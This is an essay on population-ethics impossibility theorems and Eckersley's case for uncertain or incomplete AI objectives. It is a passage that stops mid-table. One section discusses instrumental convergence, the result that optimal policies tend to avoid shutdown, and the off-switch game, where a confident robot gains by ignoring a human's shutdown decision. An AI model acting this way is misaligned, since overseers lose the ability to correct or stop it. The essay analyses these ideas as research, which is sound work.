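# Population ethics impossibility theorems and the case against fixed AI objectives

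## The repugnant conclusion and Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Climate policy is a common example. Rising temperatures will kill some people and prevent others from ever existing, so comparing two climate policies also means comparing populations of different sizes. A population axiology ranks possible populations, which may differ in size and members, as better, worse or equally good. Philosophers have been looking for a satisfactory one since at least 1984, when Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out, and many of their results are negative. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has published six theorems, each showing that no ranking can meet all of a short list of requirements that seem obvious. In 2018 Peter Eckersley used results of this kind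 to argue against giving AI systems a fixed objective.

Welfare here means how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Zero is neutral, and a life just above zero is barely worth living. According to Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Parfit described such a life as one whose ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies, or one of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

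Two simple axiologies serve as reference points: the total view, on which the better population is the one with more total welfare, and the average view, on which it is the one with higher average welfare.

The total view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Parfit's original wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, starts from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. If ten billion people each have welfare 100, their total is one trillion. Two trillion people at welfare 1 have twice that total, so on the total view their world is better. Raising welfare in the first world doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the second population can always be larger.

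The average view avoids this, but Parfit had a counterexample for it too. He imagined a hell in which most people have lives far worse than nothing, and the tyrants who run it promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. The children would raise the average, so the average view implies that people there ought to have them. The view also implies what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a miserable life can be better than adding good ones. If 100 people have welfare 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 98.9, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to 75, so the miserable addition is better on this view.

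### The mere addition paradox

So far the repugnant conclusion might look like a quirk of adding up welfare. Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches it without assuming that totals matter. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lays it out as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anybody else, does not make a population worse.
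- Of two populations of the same size, the one with both a higher average and more equality is better.
- Betterness is transitive: if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A.
- The repugnant conclusion is false.

By the first claim, adding 10 people at welfare 50 to a population of 10 people at welfare 100 does not make the outcome worse. By the second claim, 20 people at 80 are better than this mixed population, because the average rises from 75 to 80 and the inequality disappears. By transitivity, 20 people at 80 are therefore better than 10 at 100. The two steps can be repeated, and each round doubles the population and leaves everyone at four fifths of the previous welfare level. After twenty rounds, there are more than ten million people at a welfare of about 1.15.

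The transitivity step in this argument needs "at least as good", but "no worse" implies this only if the two populations are comparable. Arrhenius notes that this version, which goes back to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, is similar to Parfit's own paradox but not the same. Parfit had doubts about the first claim, and wrote to Arrhenius that most people find it easy to believe that adding people whose lives are only just worth living makes things worse.

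Several theories avoid the repugnant conclusion by giving up one of the first two claims, and each pays for it:

- Ng proposed a compromise that behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. In Arrhenius's example the population is one person at 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the unhappy addition wins.
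- Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson subtract a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before summing. If the level is 5, then 100 people at 4 count for −100 and ten people at −1 count for −60. A world where every life is worth living comes out worse than a world where none is.
- Theodore Sider considered a principle that gives the most weight to the best-off. If each person counts half as much as the one above, two people at 12 and 7 score 15.5 while two people at 10 score only 15, although the second pair has more welfare and shares it equally. Sider rejected the principle because of results like this.

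### Arrhenius's second theorem

Testing theories of population ethics one at a time can't rule out a good one, because someone can always invent another. Arrhenius instead starts with adequacy conditions, which are requirements that an acceptable axiology should meet, and proves that certain sets of them conflict.

Arrhenius's full treatment is a monograph, *Population Ethics*, which Academia Europaea's page *Gustaf Arrhenius* lists as forthcoming from Oxford University Press in 2014. *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2023) still cited it as forthcoming, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. (*The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, which Arrhenius co-edited, is a different book.) The most readable proofs of the six theorems are in Teruji Thomas's short note *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (April 2016), which shortens most of them to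 a few lines each.

The second theorem is the easiest to follow. It has four conditions:

- **Dominance Addition.** If everyone in a population becomes better off, and some extra people with positive welfare come into existence too, the result is at least as good as the original.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any number of well-off people, a lower level of welfare, and a level in between. There is some number of people at the lower level, perhaps a huge one, such that having everyone at the in-between level is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
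- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is at one level, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- **Quality.** There is some population of equally excellent lives that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.

Quality only promises that some excellent population of this kind exists. Suppose it is 10 people at welfare 100.

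| Population | Total welfare | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | (start) |
| The same 10 at 101, plus 990 at 1 | 2,000 | At least as good, by Dominance Addition |
| 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | At least as good, by Inequality Aversion |
| 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | Better, by Egalitarian Dominance |
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | At least as good, by Quality |

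The last row repeats the first. Transitivity implies that 1,000 people at welfare level 3 are better than 10 people at level 100, but the Quality condition implies that the 10 are at least as good as the 1,000, so no consistent ranking can satisfy both.

The proof does not assume the total view and uses totals only to choose the number 990. Under Inequality Aversion, some number of worse-off people is enough to justify the trade, but the principle doesn't specify the number. 990 is a natural choice because the ten people's loss of 99 points each then exactly equals the others' gain of one point each. Anyone who wants more people to benefit before accepting the trade can use a larger number, and the same cycle results.

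Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition as a weaker claim, that the original population is *not better* than the enlarged one. This is still enough for a contradiction. By Quality, a population of 10 people at 100 is at least as good as one of 1,000 people at 3. The population at 3 is better than one of 1,000 people at 2, which is at least as good as the mixed population in the second row. So the original population of ten is better than the mixed population, which the weaker claim rules out.

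The total view rejects Quality, and the average view rejects Dominance Addition because the average falls from 100 to 2 in the second row even though nobody has lost anything. But Inequality Aversion looks like the least plausible condition in this example, since ten people drop from 101 to 2 so that 990 others can gain one point each. Thornley reports in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that Arrhenius concedes the condition is not especially compelling on its own and defends it by deriving it from a gentler one, Non-Elitism. Under Non-Elitism, a slight loss for one better-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to the level where that person ends up.

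The derivation is a series of small trades. Each of the ten people drops from 101 to 100, and in exchange some people rise from 1 to 100. Then everyone at 100 drops to 99, and more people rise from 1 to 99. After 99 rounds, everyone is at 2. Each trade looks generous on its own, but the series requires an enormous population. Even if raising one person were enough to compensate for each one-point loss, the number of people at the top level would double every round, growing from ten to about 6 × 10^30.

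### The sixth theorem

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so they can drop Quality, and the second theorem is not a problem for them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore uses a weaker condition, based on avoiding the *very* repugnant conclusion. This is the conclusion that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of people suffering terribly, there is a better population made up of those sufferers and people whose lives are barely worth living.

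The total view has this consequence as well. Ten people at welfare 100 have a total of 1,000. A thousand people at −100 have a total of −100,000, but adding 102,000 people at welfare 1 brings the total to 2,000. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness. The weaker demand matters because a theorem that uses it also applies to people who hold that position.

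The sixth theorem's five conditions, in words:

- **Egalitarian Dominance**, as before.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person never outweighs lifting others from barely good lives to excellent ones, provided there are enough of the others.
- **Non-Elitism**, as above.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of people at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
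- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whatever population already exists, there are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones.

Thomas's proof begins with some excellent lives and many barely good ones. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority lowers some of the barely good lives, one welfare level at a time, until they are terrible, while raising others to excellent. Weak Non-Sadism then replaces the terrible lives with many barely good ones. Non-Elitism lowers everyone to the same level just above zero, and Egalitarian Dominance raises them all by one level. Together, these steps imply that, given a certain background population, adding excellent lives is worse than adding enough barely good ones. Another round of General Non-Extreme Priority introduces terrible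 lives into the better addition, which contradicts Weak Quality Addition.

This result nearly contradicts Weak Quality Addition, but the proof has a gap. In Arrhenius's 2011 wording, the background population is fixed first, and the choice of terrible lives can depend on it. But the last round of the proof adds excellent lives to the background, and the number needed depends on how many terrible lives there are and how terrible they are. Adding these excellent lives may change the terrible lives, which may in turn change the number of excellent lives needed. Thomas found the gap and proved a slightly weaker conclusion, in which the background may depend on the terrible lives. Thornley keeps the theorem in its original form by strengthening Weak Quality Addition a little, so that one fixed set of terrible lives has to work for every background. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting the original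 condition but rejecting the stronger one, and Thomas remarks that the difference between the two conclusions is hard even to understand.

### What the theorems assume

These arguments assume that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that it might not be, which would allow all the conditions to hold together. Arrhenius replies that the theorems have counterparts about what one ought to choose, which don't assume transitivity and lead to situations where every available option is forbidden. Giving up transitivity therefore avoids the contradiction but not these dilemmas.

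The theorems also require welfare to be comparable between people, but only as higher or lower, so figures like 100 and 2 are just illustrations. And they assume that a population of any size is possible at any welfare level, which Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, calls the No-Limit Assumption. This assumption matters because the populations involved can be as large as 6 × 10^30.

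The impossibility theorems in Arrhenius's 2011 paper do not require completeness, the condition that any two populations be comparable. Arrhenius defines an axiology there as a possibly incomplete ranking, and the proofs hold under that definition. However, a separate theorem in Arrhenius's 2000 paper does require completeness, and Arrhenius grants there that an incomplete ranking can avoid the repugnant conclusion by treating a small population with excellent lives and a vast one with drab lives as incomparable.

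Suppose we keep the cautious version of Dominance Addition and treat 10 people at 100 as incomparable with every later row of the table. Then nothing repugnant follows, and the first three conditions hold for these populations. Quality fails, because it requires the ten to be *at least as good as* the thousand, and they are only incomparable. So incompleteness is a mild way of giving up one of the conditions. This option is unavailable with Thomas's stronger Dominance Addition, because the first three conditions then imply the repugnant conclusion. Likewise, the first four conditions of the sixth theorem imply a very repugnant result, and a ranking with gaps has to violate one of them to avoid it.

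Arrhenius doubts that these gaps in comparability have a good rationale. He asks why a population of excellent lives should be incomparable with one of barely good lives if welfare is comparable between people and is all that matters. That seems a fair challenge to someone who thinks only welfare matters, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks other things, such as liberty, matter too.

### Lexical views

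Critics have recently focused most on the assumption that a finite chain of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare. Thomas's example of a slight difference is the welfare a person gets from one gram of chocolate. Every proof that moves from an excellent life to a bad one in small steps depends on this assumption.

Thornley reports that Thomas (in a 2018 paper) and Erik Carlson questioned this, and illustrates the doubt with a story from Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which consists of mild pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. If autonomy, love or meaning never come in slight amounts, no series of slight improvements can turn the oyster's life into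 one like Haydn's.

A lexical view gives every life two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower goods, and the lower score only breaks ties. Summing each score over a population gives what Thornley calls Lexical Totalism, on which two lives differ slightly only if their higher scores are equal. This view meets all five conditions of the sixth theorem. Excellent lives add higher goods, terrible lives subtract them, and barely good lives add none, so no number of barely good lives can make up for the terrible ones. Each small trade is still acceptable, but no series of them leads from excellent lives to terrible ones. Lexical Totalism violates Inequality Aversion, but without small steps between excellent and terrible lives, that condition no longer follows from Non-Elitism. It also amounts to the claim that enough oysters living a hundred years instead of ninety-nine could make up for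 the loss of Haydn.

The obvious reply is that autonomy and meaning come in degrees, and that slightly less of either makes a life only slightly worse. In defense of lexical views, Jacob Nebel suggests that whether a life is meaningful at all may matter most, and Carlson suggests that a very good life may need several goods together, so that losing one is a large loss. Thornley finds none of these arguments decisive for either side, because nobody has a settled theory of what makes a life go well.

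### Risk

Thornley's own theorem does not depend on whether welfare comes in jumps, because the *probability* of a jump can be as small as one likes. The theorem replaces the two conditions that rely on slight differences with risky versions. In the risky version of Non-Elitism, one person faces a slightly higher chance of dropping from a life with autonomy to a life of mere pleasure, and a gain in pleasure for enough other people makes up for it. The extra chance could be 10^−100. If a coin with that chance of heads had been flipped a million times a millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance that it had landed heads even once would be below 10^−73.

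Suppose that the acceptable increase in risk is one in *k* and that a small gain in pleasure for *n* people compensates for it. After *k* such trades, the person is certain to lose their autonomy, and *kn* others have gained a little pleasure. By transitivity, their gain compensates for that loss. This is ordinary Non-Elitism applied across the gap that the lexical view relied on. The rest of the sixth theorem's proof then follows.

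Lexical Totalism, extended to risky choices by taking expected scores, violates the risky condition. It implies that a 10^−100 chance of one person losing autonomy outweighs any amount of pleasure for any number of others. A committed lexicalist can accept this, but it is far harder to believe than the verdict about Haydn, and every real choice carries risks of that size.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson considered whether introducing risk could avoid the impossibility, since the original conditions don't cover gambles and all real policies are gambles. Their answer uses a principle from decision theory, that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well however things go and better in some possible case. In a coin toss, for example, heads might produce the same population whatever anyone chooses, while tails produces one of the populations in the table above. The principle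 then ranks the gambles in the same way as those populations, so the cycle returns. The same method extends any of the impossibility theorems to risky options, again without assuming completeness. The extension keeps the original theorem's assumptions, including small steps, so a lexical view that escapes the original also escapes the extension, but Thornley's result blocks that escape.

Risk also creates problems for theories that seemed to avoid them. The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion when outcomes are certain. But if one option guarantees a population at welfare 100, and another gives a 99% chance of a vast population at welfare 1 and a 1% chance of a population at 20,000, the gamble has an expected average of about 201. It is therefore better on the average view, even though it will almost certainly produce the vast population at welfare 1. Similarly, on the total view,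 a near-certainty of a population in misery can be better than a guaranteed good one, if the remaining small probability is of a large enough happy population. Arrhenius and Stefánsson trace both results to the lack of an upper limit on how good a population can be. They are sceptical of theories with such a limit, which would block both results, but they concede that the results may be some reason to reconsider.

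## Eckersley's argument that high-stakes AI needs uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) used these theorems to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions. An objective function scores outcomes, so that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Amanda Askell presented an early version of the paper as a poster at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. The full paper went online in December 2018, and Eckersley's homepage lists it as a paper at the 2019 SafeAI workshop.

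Eckersley is concerned with systems whose job is to affect people's welfare or existence, not with self-driving cars and trolley problems, which he thinks get too much attention. His examples are autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal courts, software that helps hospitals allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, and open-ended AI that takes important actions without its designers' input. He also includes rigid bureaucracies. Britain's National Health Service already uses quality-adjusted life years, and the theorems apply to that measure whether a person or a computer calculates it.

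One problem with this list is that the theorems depend on comparing populations of different sizes, and a parole decision rarely changes how many people will ever exist. When the number of people is fixed, the total view satisfies all four conditions of Arrhenius's second theorem. Eckersley points out that medical decisions affect fertility and that chains of small decisions can add up. He also expects similar clashes among other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fair risk scores. But this broader claim is a conjecture, so the argument from population ethics is strongest for open-ended AI.

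### Learning and blending values

Eckersley argues that the theorems still apply if a system learns a complete ranking from people's choices instead of being given one by its designers, and that those choices already contain the conflict. Someone who shares Arrhenius's intuitions will agree, if asked, with every step of the four-step cycle that leads from ten people at welfare 100 to a thousand people at welfare 3 and back. A learner that gives each population a single score has to contradict one of these answers. More data won't resolve the conflict, because it doesn't come from random error in the answers.

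Blending theories fails for a similar reason. Suppose a designer adds total welfare to average welfare, and weights the average so that the two count equally in a population of ten billion. In a population of a trillion with the same average, the average contributes only about 1% of the score, so the blend behaves like the total view and leads to the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley also considers more complex mixtures, such as a "parliament" in which moral theories vote, and thinks they all have some version of this exchange-rate problem. The theorems apply to any blend that produces a complete ranking.

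The remaining option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as many philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a high-stakes system now, when the question is so uncertain and there is so little political agreement. This objection is about legitimacy, and it may also apply to a system without a complete ranking, which still has to act and may favour one disputed condition over another when it does.

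### Eckersley's six conclusions

Eckersley lists six bad conclusions and states that every complete ranking implies at least one of them. He takes them from the 2000 theorem of Arrhenius, which has three conditions to meet and three conclusions to avoid, but his paraphrase changes several:

- **Sadistic Conclusion.** Arrhenius means that it can *sometimes* be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare. In Eckersley's version, for *any* large enough addition of people with positive welfare to a very happy population, adding a few tortured people is better. The workshop version by Eckersley has "almost-as-happy people" instead.
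- **Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** Arrhenius's theorem needs only *some* case in which an unequal population with a lower average is better than an equal one of the same size. Eckersley lists the "Very" Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, on which this happens for every equal population of two or more.
- **Dominance.** Arrhenius requires a population to be better if everyone in it is happier than anyone in another population of the same size. Eckersley's bad conclusion is that the less happy population can be *better*, so a tie is allowed.

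Read literally, Eckersley's list of six conclusions isn't an impossibility result, because a ranking on which all populations are equally good avoids all six. Arrhenius's dominance condition excludes that ranking. Eckersley calls his statements informal, and restoring Arrhenius's wording fixes the problem, so Eckersley's main argument still holds.

### Leaving gaps in the ranking

Eckersley's first proposal is an incomplete ranking. AI systems that learn from comparisons usually treat "I can't decide" as either no information or a near-tie. Eckersley thinks people are sometimes torn instead. If two lives were exactly tied, a slight improvement to one would make it rank higher. But someone who can't rank a rock star's life against a philosopher's usually still can't after the rock star becomes slightly happier.

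His first theorem gives the minimum number of gaps. Suppose the conditions require each of the outcomes w1, w2, …, wn to be at least as good as the one before it, and w1 to be at least as good as wn. If a ranking obeys every step except the last, where it leaves w1 and wn incomparable, then by transitivity wn is at least as good as w1, so the two are comparable after all. The same contradiction arises wherever the single gap is, so a ranking that reverses none of the steps must leave the outcomes incomparable at two or more of them.

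(Eckersley writes every step as "at least as good as", which would allow all the outcomes to be equally good. At least one step has to be strict, and in the four-step cycle Egalitarian Dominance provides it.)

Making two pairs in the cycle incomparable makes other pairs incomparable too. For example, if the ten people at 100 are incomparable with both of their neighbours in the cycle, they must also be incomparable with the thousand at 2. There are three ways to choose the two pairs while keeping Egalitarian Dominance, and each leaves at least three of the six pairs among the four populations incomparable.

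Whether gaps in a ranking escape an impossibility theorem depends on how the theorem's conditions are worded. Even a very simple ranking with gaps escapes Arrhenius's 2000 theorem. A ranking that compares populations of the same size by total welfare, and leaves all other pairs incomparable, meets the theorem's three conditions and avoids its three bad conclusions. But it does not rank ten excellent lives as better than eleven lives of torture.

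Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, had already closed this loophole. The theorem covers incomplete rankings because its conditions require some populations to be *at least as good as* others. For instance, adding people with good lives must be at least as good as adding people with bad ones, and adding some excellent population must be at least as good as adding any number of barely good lives. The same-size ranking fails these two conditions and meets the other three. Since the proof is a five-step cycle, these two failures are exactly Eckersley's minimum of two gaps.

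Incomplete rankings therefore meet only a weaker set of conditions, with "not worse than" in place of "at least as good as". Eckersley acknowledges this and calls it "uncertain satisfaction". The weakening needs a defence, though, because the same-size ranking shows how little "not worse than" can require.

### Vagueness

The best defence appeals to vagueness. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares the theorems that proceed by small steps to an old puzzle about tallness. A thousand people stand in a row, each a millimetre shorter than the last, from two metres down to one. The first person is tall, and losing a millimetre never seems to stop anyone from being tall, yet the last person is not tall. On one common account, a cutoff exists, but no particular millimetre is definitely it, which is why each step looks right. Thomas thinks that chains leading from excellent lives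 to barely good ones work the same way.

Thomas's toy model has a level of sufficiency somewhere between 10 and 100. It ranks populations first by how many lives reach that level, then by total welfare. Any population at 101 is therefore definitely better than any population at 1, so the repugnant conclusion is definitely false. If everyone's welfare is lowered one point at a time, with many people added at each step, each step is an improvement unless the level of sufficiency falls within that one point. This happens for at most one in ninety of the level's possible positions. The claim that a given step is an improvement is therefore true to a degree of at least 89/90, and none of these claims is definitely false.

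This only works for long chains. The four-step cycle has one large drop, from 101 to 2, which the toy model definitely rejects. Thomas is content with this, having argued separately that Inequality Aversion is unconvincing, but the model doesn't help someone who accepts Inequality Aversion.

Vagueness also differs slightly from incomparability. The theories of vagueness that Thomas concentrates on allow that, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good, even when it is indeterminate which. Thomas sees this as an advantage, because in these chains the next population does look better, and it would have no reason to if the two were simply incomparable. We can still get an incomplete ranking from a vague one by keeping only the comparisons that hold wherever the cutoff lies, but this treats a claim that is almost definitely true the same as one that is only half true.

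Eckersley cites John Broome's theory as a plausible example of an uncertain objective. It is a critical-level view with a vague level. Whatever the level, the thousand at 2 are as good as the mixed population of ten at 101 and 990 at 1, and the thousand at 3 are better. But the ten people at 100 are better than the mixed population only if the level is above about 1.01, and better than the thousand at 3 only if it is above about 2.02. If the level could be anywhere between 0 and 10, both comparisons with the ten are indeterminate, so the ordering again has two gaps.

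The drawback is that, because of these gaps, a policy can harm someone without counting as worse. Adding a thousand people at welfare 5 changes the value of a population by anything from −5,000 to +5,000, depending on where the level is. If the same policy also lowers an existing person's welfare by 100 points, it is indeterminate whether the policy makes things worse.

Risk also creates a problem for Derek Parfit's late "Imprecise Lexical View", which holds that each extra life worth living adds undiminished value, but that no number of barely good lives is better than many excellent ones. Thomas compares a guaranteed population of barely good lives with a gamble that almost certainly produces a tenth as many, and otherwise produces the excellent population. If the chance of the excellent population is, for example, one in a trillion trillion, the guarantee looks better. That limits how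 much better the excellent population can be, and since extra lives don't lose value, enough barely good lives would outweigh it. Thomas's argument never uses an exact ratio of values, so calling the values imprecise doesn't block it.

Thomas admits that the toy models are not very promising in themselves. In *Are spectrum arguments defused by vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) concludes that at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness, and that this might often be the most natural diagnosis.

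### Probabilities over complete rankings

Eckersley's second proposal assigns probabilities to complete rankings. A system might be 70% confident that one outcome is better than another and 30% confident of the reverse. He proves that at least one step in an n-step cycle must then fail with probability 1/n or more. His proof derives bounds on the probabilities of neighbouring comparisons and solves for the best case, but a shorter proof is possible. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the n steps, so the expected number of broken steps is at least 1. This number is the sum of the steps' probabilities of failing, and n numbers that sum to at least 1 can't all be below 1/n.

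For the four-step cycle, the bound is 1/4. If a model assigns 90% probability to each step, its failure probabilities sum to 0.4, less than the required minimum of 1, so its answers can't come from any probability distribution over consistent rankings.

Four simple rankings show that the bound is exact:

| Ranking | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Total view | Quality |
| Average view | Dominance Addition |
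| The population with the happiest single person is better | Inequality Aversion |
| All populations are equally good | Egalitarian Dominance |

With 25% confidence in each ranking, every condition has a 1/4 chance of failing. But hardly anyone takes the last ranking seriously. If Egalitarian Dominance is certain, one of the other three conditions must fail, so at least one of them has a 1/3 or greater chance of failing.

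Uncertainty therefore spreads violations across the four conditions without reducing their average number. The total view breaks one condition, and the even mixture also breaks one on average. Eckersley accepts that violations will still occur, but argues that choosing among reasonably well-supported actions at least won't systematically favour some goals over others. That is a benefit if the conditions matter about equally. Someone who thinks Quality is the least important condition should prefer the total view, because the mixture has a 3/4 chance of breaking a more important one.

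### Would uncertainty make AI less dangerous?

Eckersley's second reason for wanting uncertainty is that it could make powerful agents less likely to disempower others. Many AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any specific goal has reason to take power from others, since they might get in its way. Eckersley's "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will disempower others in all or almost all cases. His "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, but he argues that agents who are unsure what is right are more likely to tolerate other agents, and notes that totalitarian politics has often rested on claims of moral certainty.

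Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the first conjecture some formal support in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The result falls short of "almost all cases", and keeping options open need not involve disempowering anyone.

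The same mechanism counts against the second conjecture. Options are useful for many goals, so uncertainty about which goal is right can make them *more* valuable. An agent split between X and Y has reason to keep both within reach until it learns more, whereas it could give up everything else if it were certain it should pursue X.

The best evidence for the second conjecture is *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Suppose a robot believes that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows which case is true and switches it off only if the action would be bad, the average is 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

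This reason gets weaker as the robot learns. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If the person also decides wrongly 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 9.4, and the robot does better by ignoring the person. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem "fully updated deference". Once an agent has learned all it can from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them.

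Moral uncertainty that comes from impossibility theorems is permanent, since no amount of learning will produce a ranking that meets every condition. But it may give an agent no reason to defer, at least if the agent simply maximises the average value over its theories. Waiting helps in the off-switch game because the person has information that the robot lacks, and people don't know how to resolve the paradoxes of population ethics either. If the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, then in the 60% case waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. An agent that maximises average value with fixed probabilities also has a complete ranking again, which Eckersley wanted to avoid.

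Later alignment work has also cited Eckersley for a broader criticism of utility functions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list the paper among eight works that question whether alignment should rest on human preferences and utility functions, and they observe that the dominant practice has not yet absorbed these debates. They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by its stakeholders. A hospital scheduling system built this way might never need to rank all possible populations, but the approach helps less with an open-ended AI, whose decisions could affect how many people ever exist.

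## How an AI could act on uncertain or incomplete values

An agent that can't rank two outcomes may still have to bring about one of them. Eckersley calls this the largest difficulty with incomplete rankings. He suggests that the agent could do nothing, ask a human supervisor, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better action, or treat the options as equally good. A very capable system could also do research that might settle the comparison. He doesn't think any of these is ideal.

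Doing nothing also leads to some population, so it is one more option to compare. Treating the options as equally good is inconsistent. If a thousand people at welfare 3 were exactly as good as ten people at 100, and also exactly as good as ten people at 101, then the two groups of ten would be equally good, even though everyone in the second group is better off.

Asking a supervisor leaves the decision to someone who may be torn between the same options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the way AI developers usually collect human judgments, which forces people to pick one of two alternatives and doesn't let them say the two are incomparable. This can make a rational person look error-prone. That matters in the off-switch game, because the robot has no reason to wait for a person it expects to err often enough.

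### Trading down

Suppose a system treats a thousand people at welfare level 3 as incomparable with ten people at 101, and also with ten at 100. It plans to bring about the ten at 101. Someone offers the thousand at 3 instead, and the system may accept, since it ranks neither outcome as better. Then someone offers the ten at 100 in place of the thousand, and it may accept again. Everyone ends up one point worse off than under the original plan, although neither trade went against the system's ranking.

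Decision theorists call this kind of exploitation a money pump. In the classic case, an agent prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so it trades from A to C to B and then pays a small fee to get back to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such cases to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, one of which is probably false. An agent can protect itself by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. A system that had given up the ten people at 101 would then refuse the ten at 100. Tan and colleagues report that Petersen (2023) turned this reply into a formal choice rule that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money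 pumps.

Gustafsson also has an argument that doesn't require the agent to actually make the bad trades. It relies on the principle that an agent should avoid situations in which it could later make itself worse off but not better off. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule can enter such a situation and then not make the bad choice.

A better objection is that the rule fills gaps in the ranking as the system makes choices. After the first trade, the system acts as if the thousand at 3 were better than the ten at 100. How each gap is filled depends on the order of the offers, so two copies with the same values can decide the same case differently. The rule also needs a record of past choices. If one copy makes the first trade and another makes the second without that record, the loss still happens.

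Gaps in a ranking also cause trouble when choosing between gambles. Suppose one gamble produces ten people at welfare level 100 on heads and a thousand at level 2 on tails, and another produces a thousand at level 3 on heads and ten at level 101 on tails. If the small populations are incomparable with the large ones, the second gamble's outcome is not better than the first's on either heads or tails. Yet the second gamble gives the same chance of each population size, with everyone one point better off. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring it. The rival principle permits choosing any gamble that is certain not to turn out worse, so it permits either one here.

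*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. Independence, a standard axiom, requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Negative Dominance requires that anyone who prefers one gamble to another also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. So allowing gaps in preferences softens the impossibility theorems in population ethics, but it leads to a new one in decision theory.

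### When every available act is wrong

Since the aim is to choose well, one might drop rankings and state directly which choices are wrong. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows that the paradox comes back. Most of his conditions take the form "if choosing this option is wrong in some situation, then choosing that one is wrong too". Suppose an agent has exactly four options, and that ten people at 100 are a population excellent enough to satisfy Quality:

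| Option | Why choosing it is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 3 | The agent could choose 1,000 people at 4 (Egalitarian Dominance) |
| 10 people at 101, plus 990 at 1 | 1,000 people at 3 are equal and have a higher average, and even choosing them is wrong (Non-Anti Egalitarianism) |
| 10 people at 100 | Everyone in this group is better off in the row above, where the extra lives are also worth living, and even that choice is wrong (Dominance Addition) |
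| 1,000 people at 4 | Choosing the 10 excellent lives is wrong, so choosing any number of barely good ones is too (Quality) |

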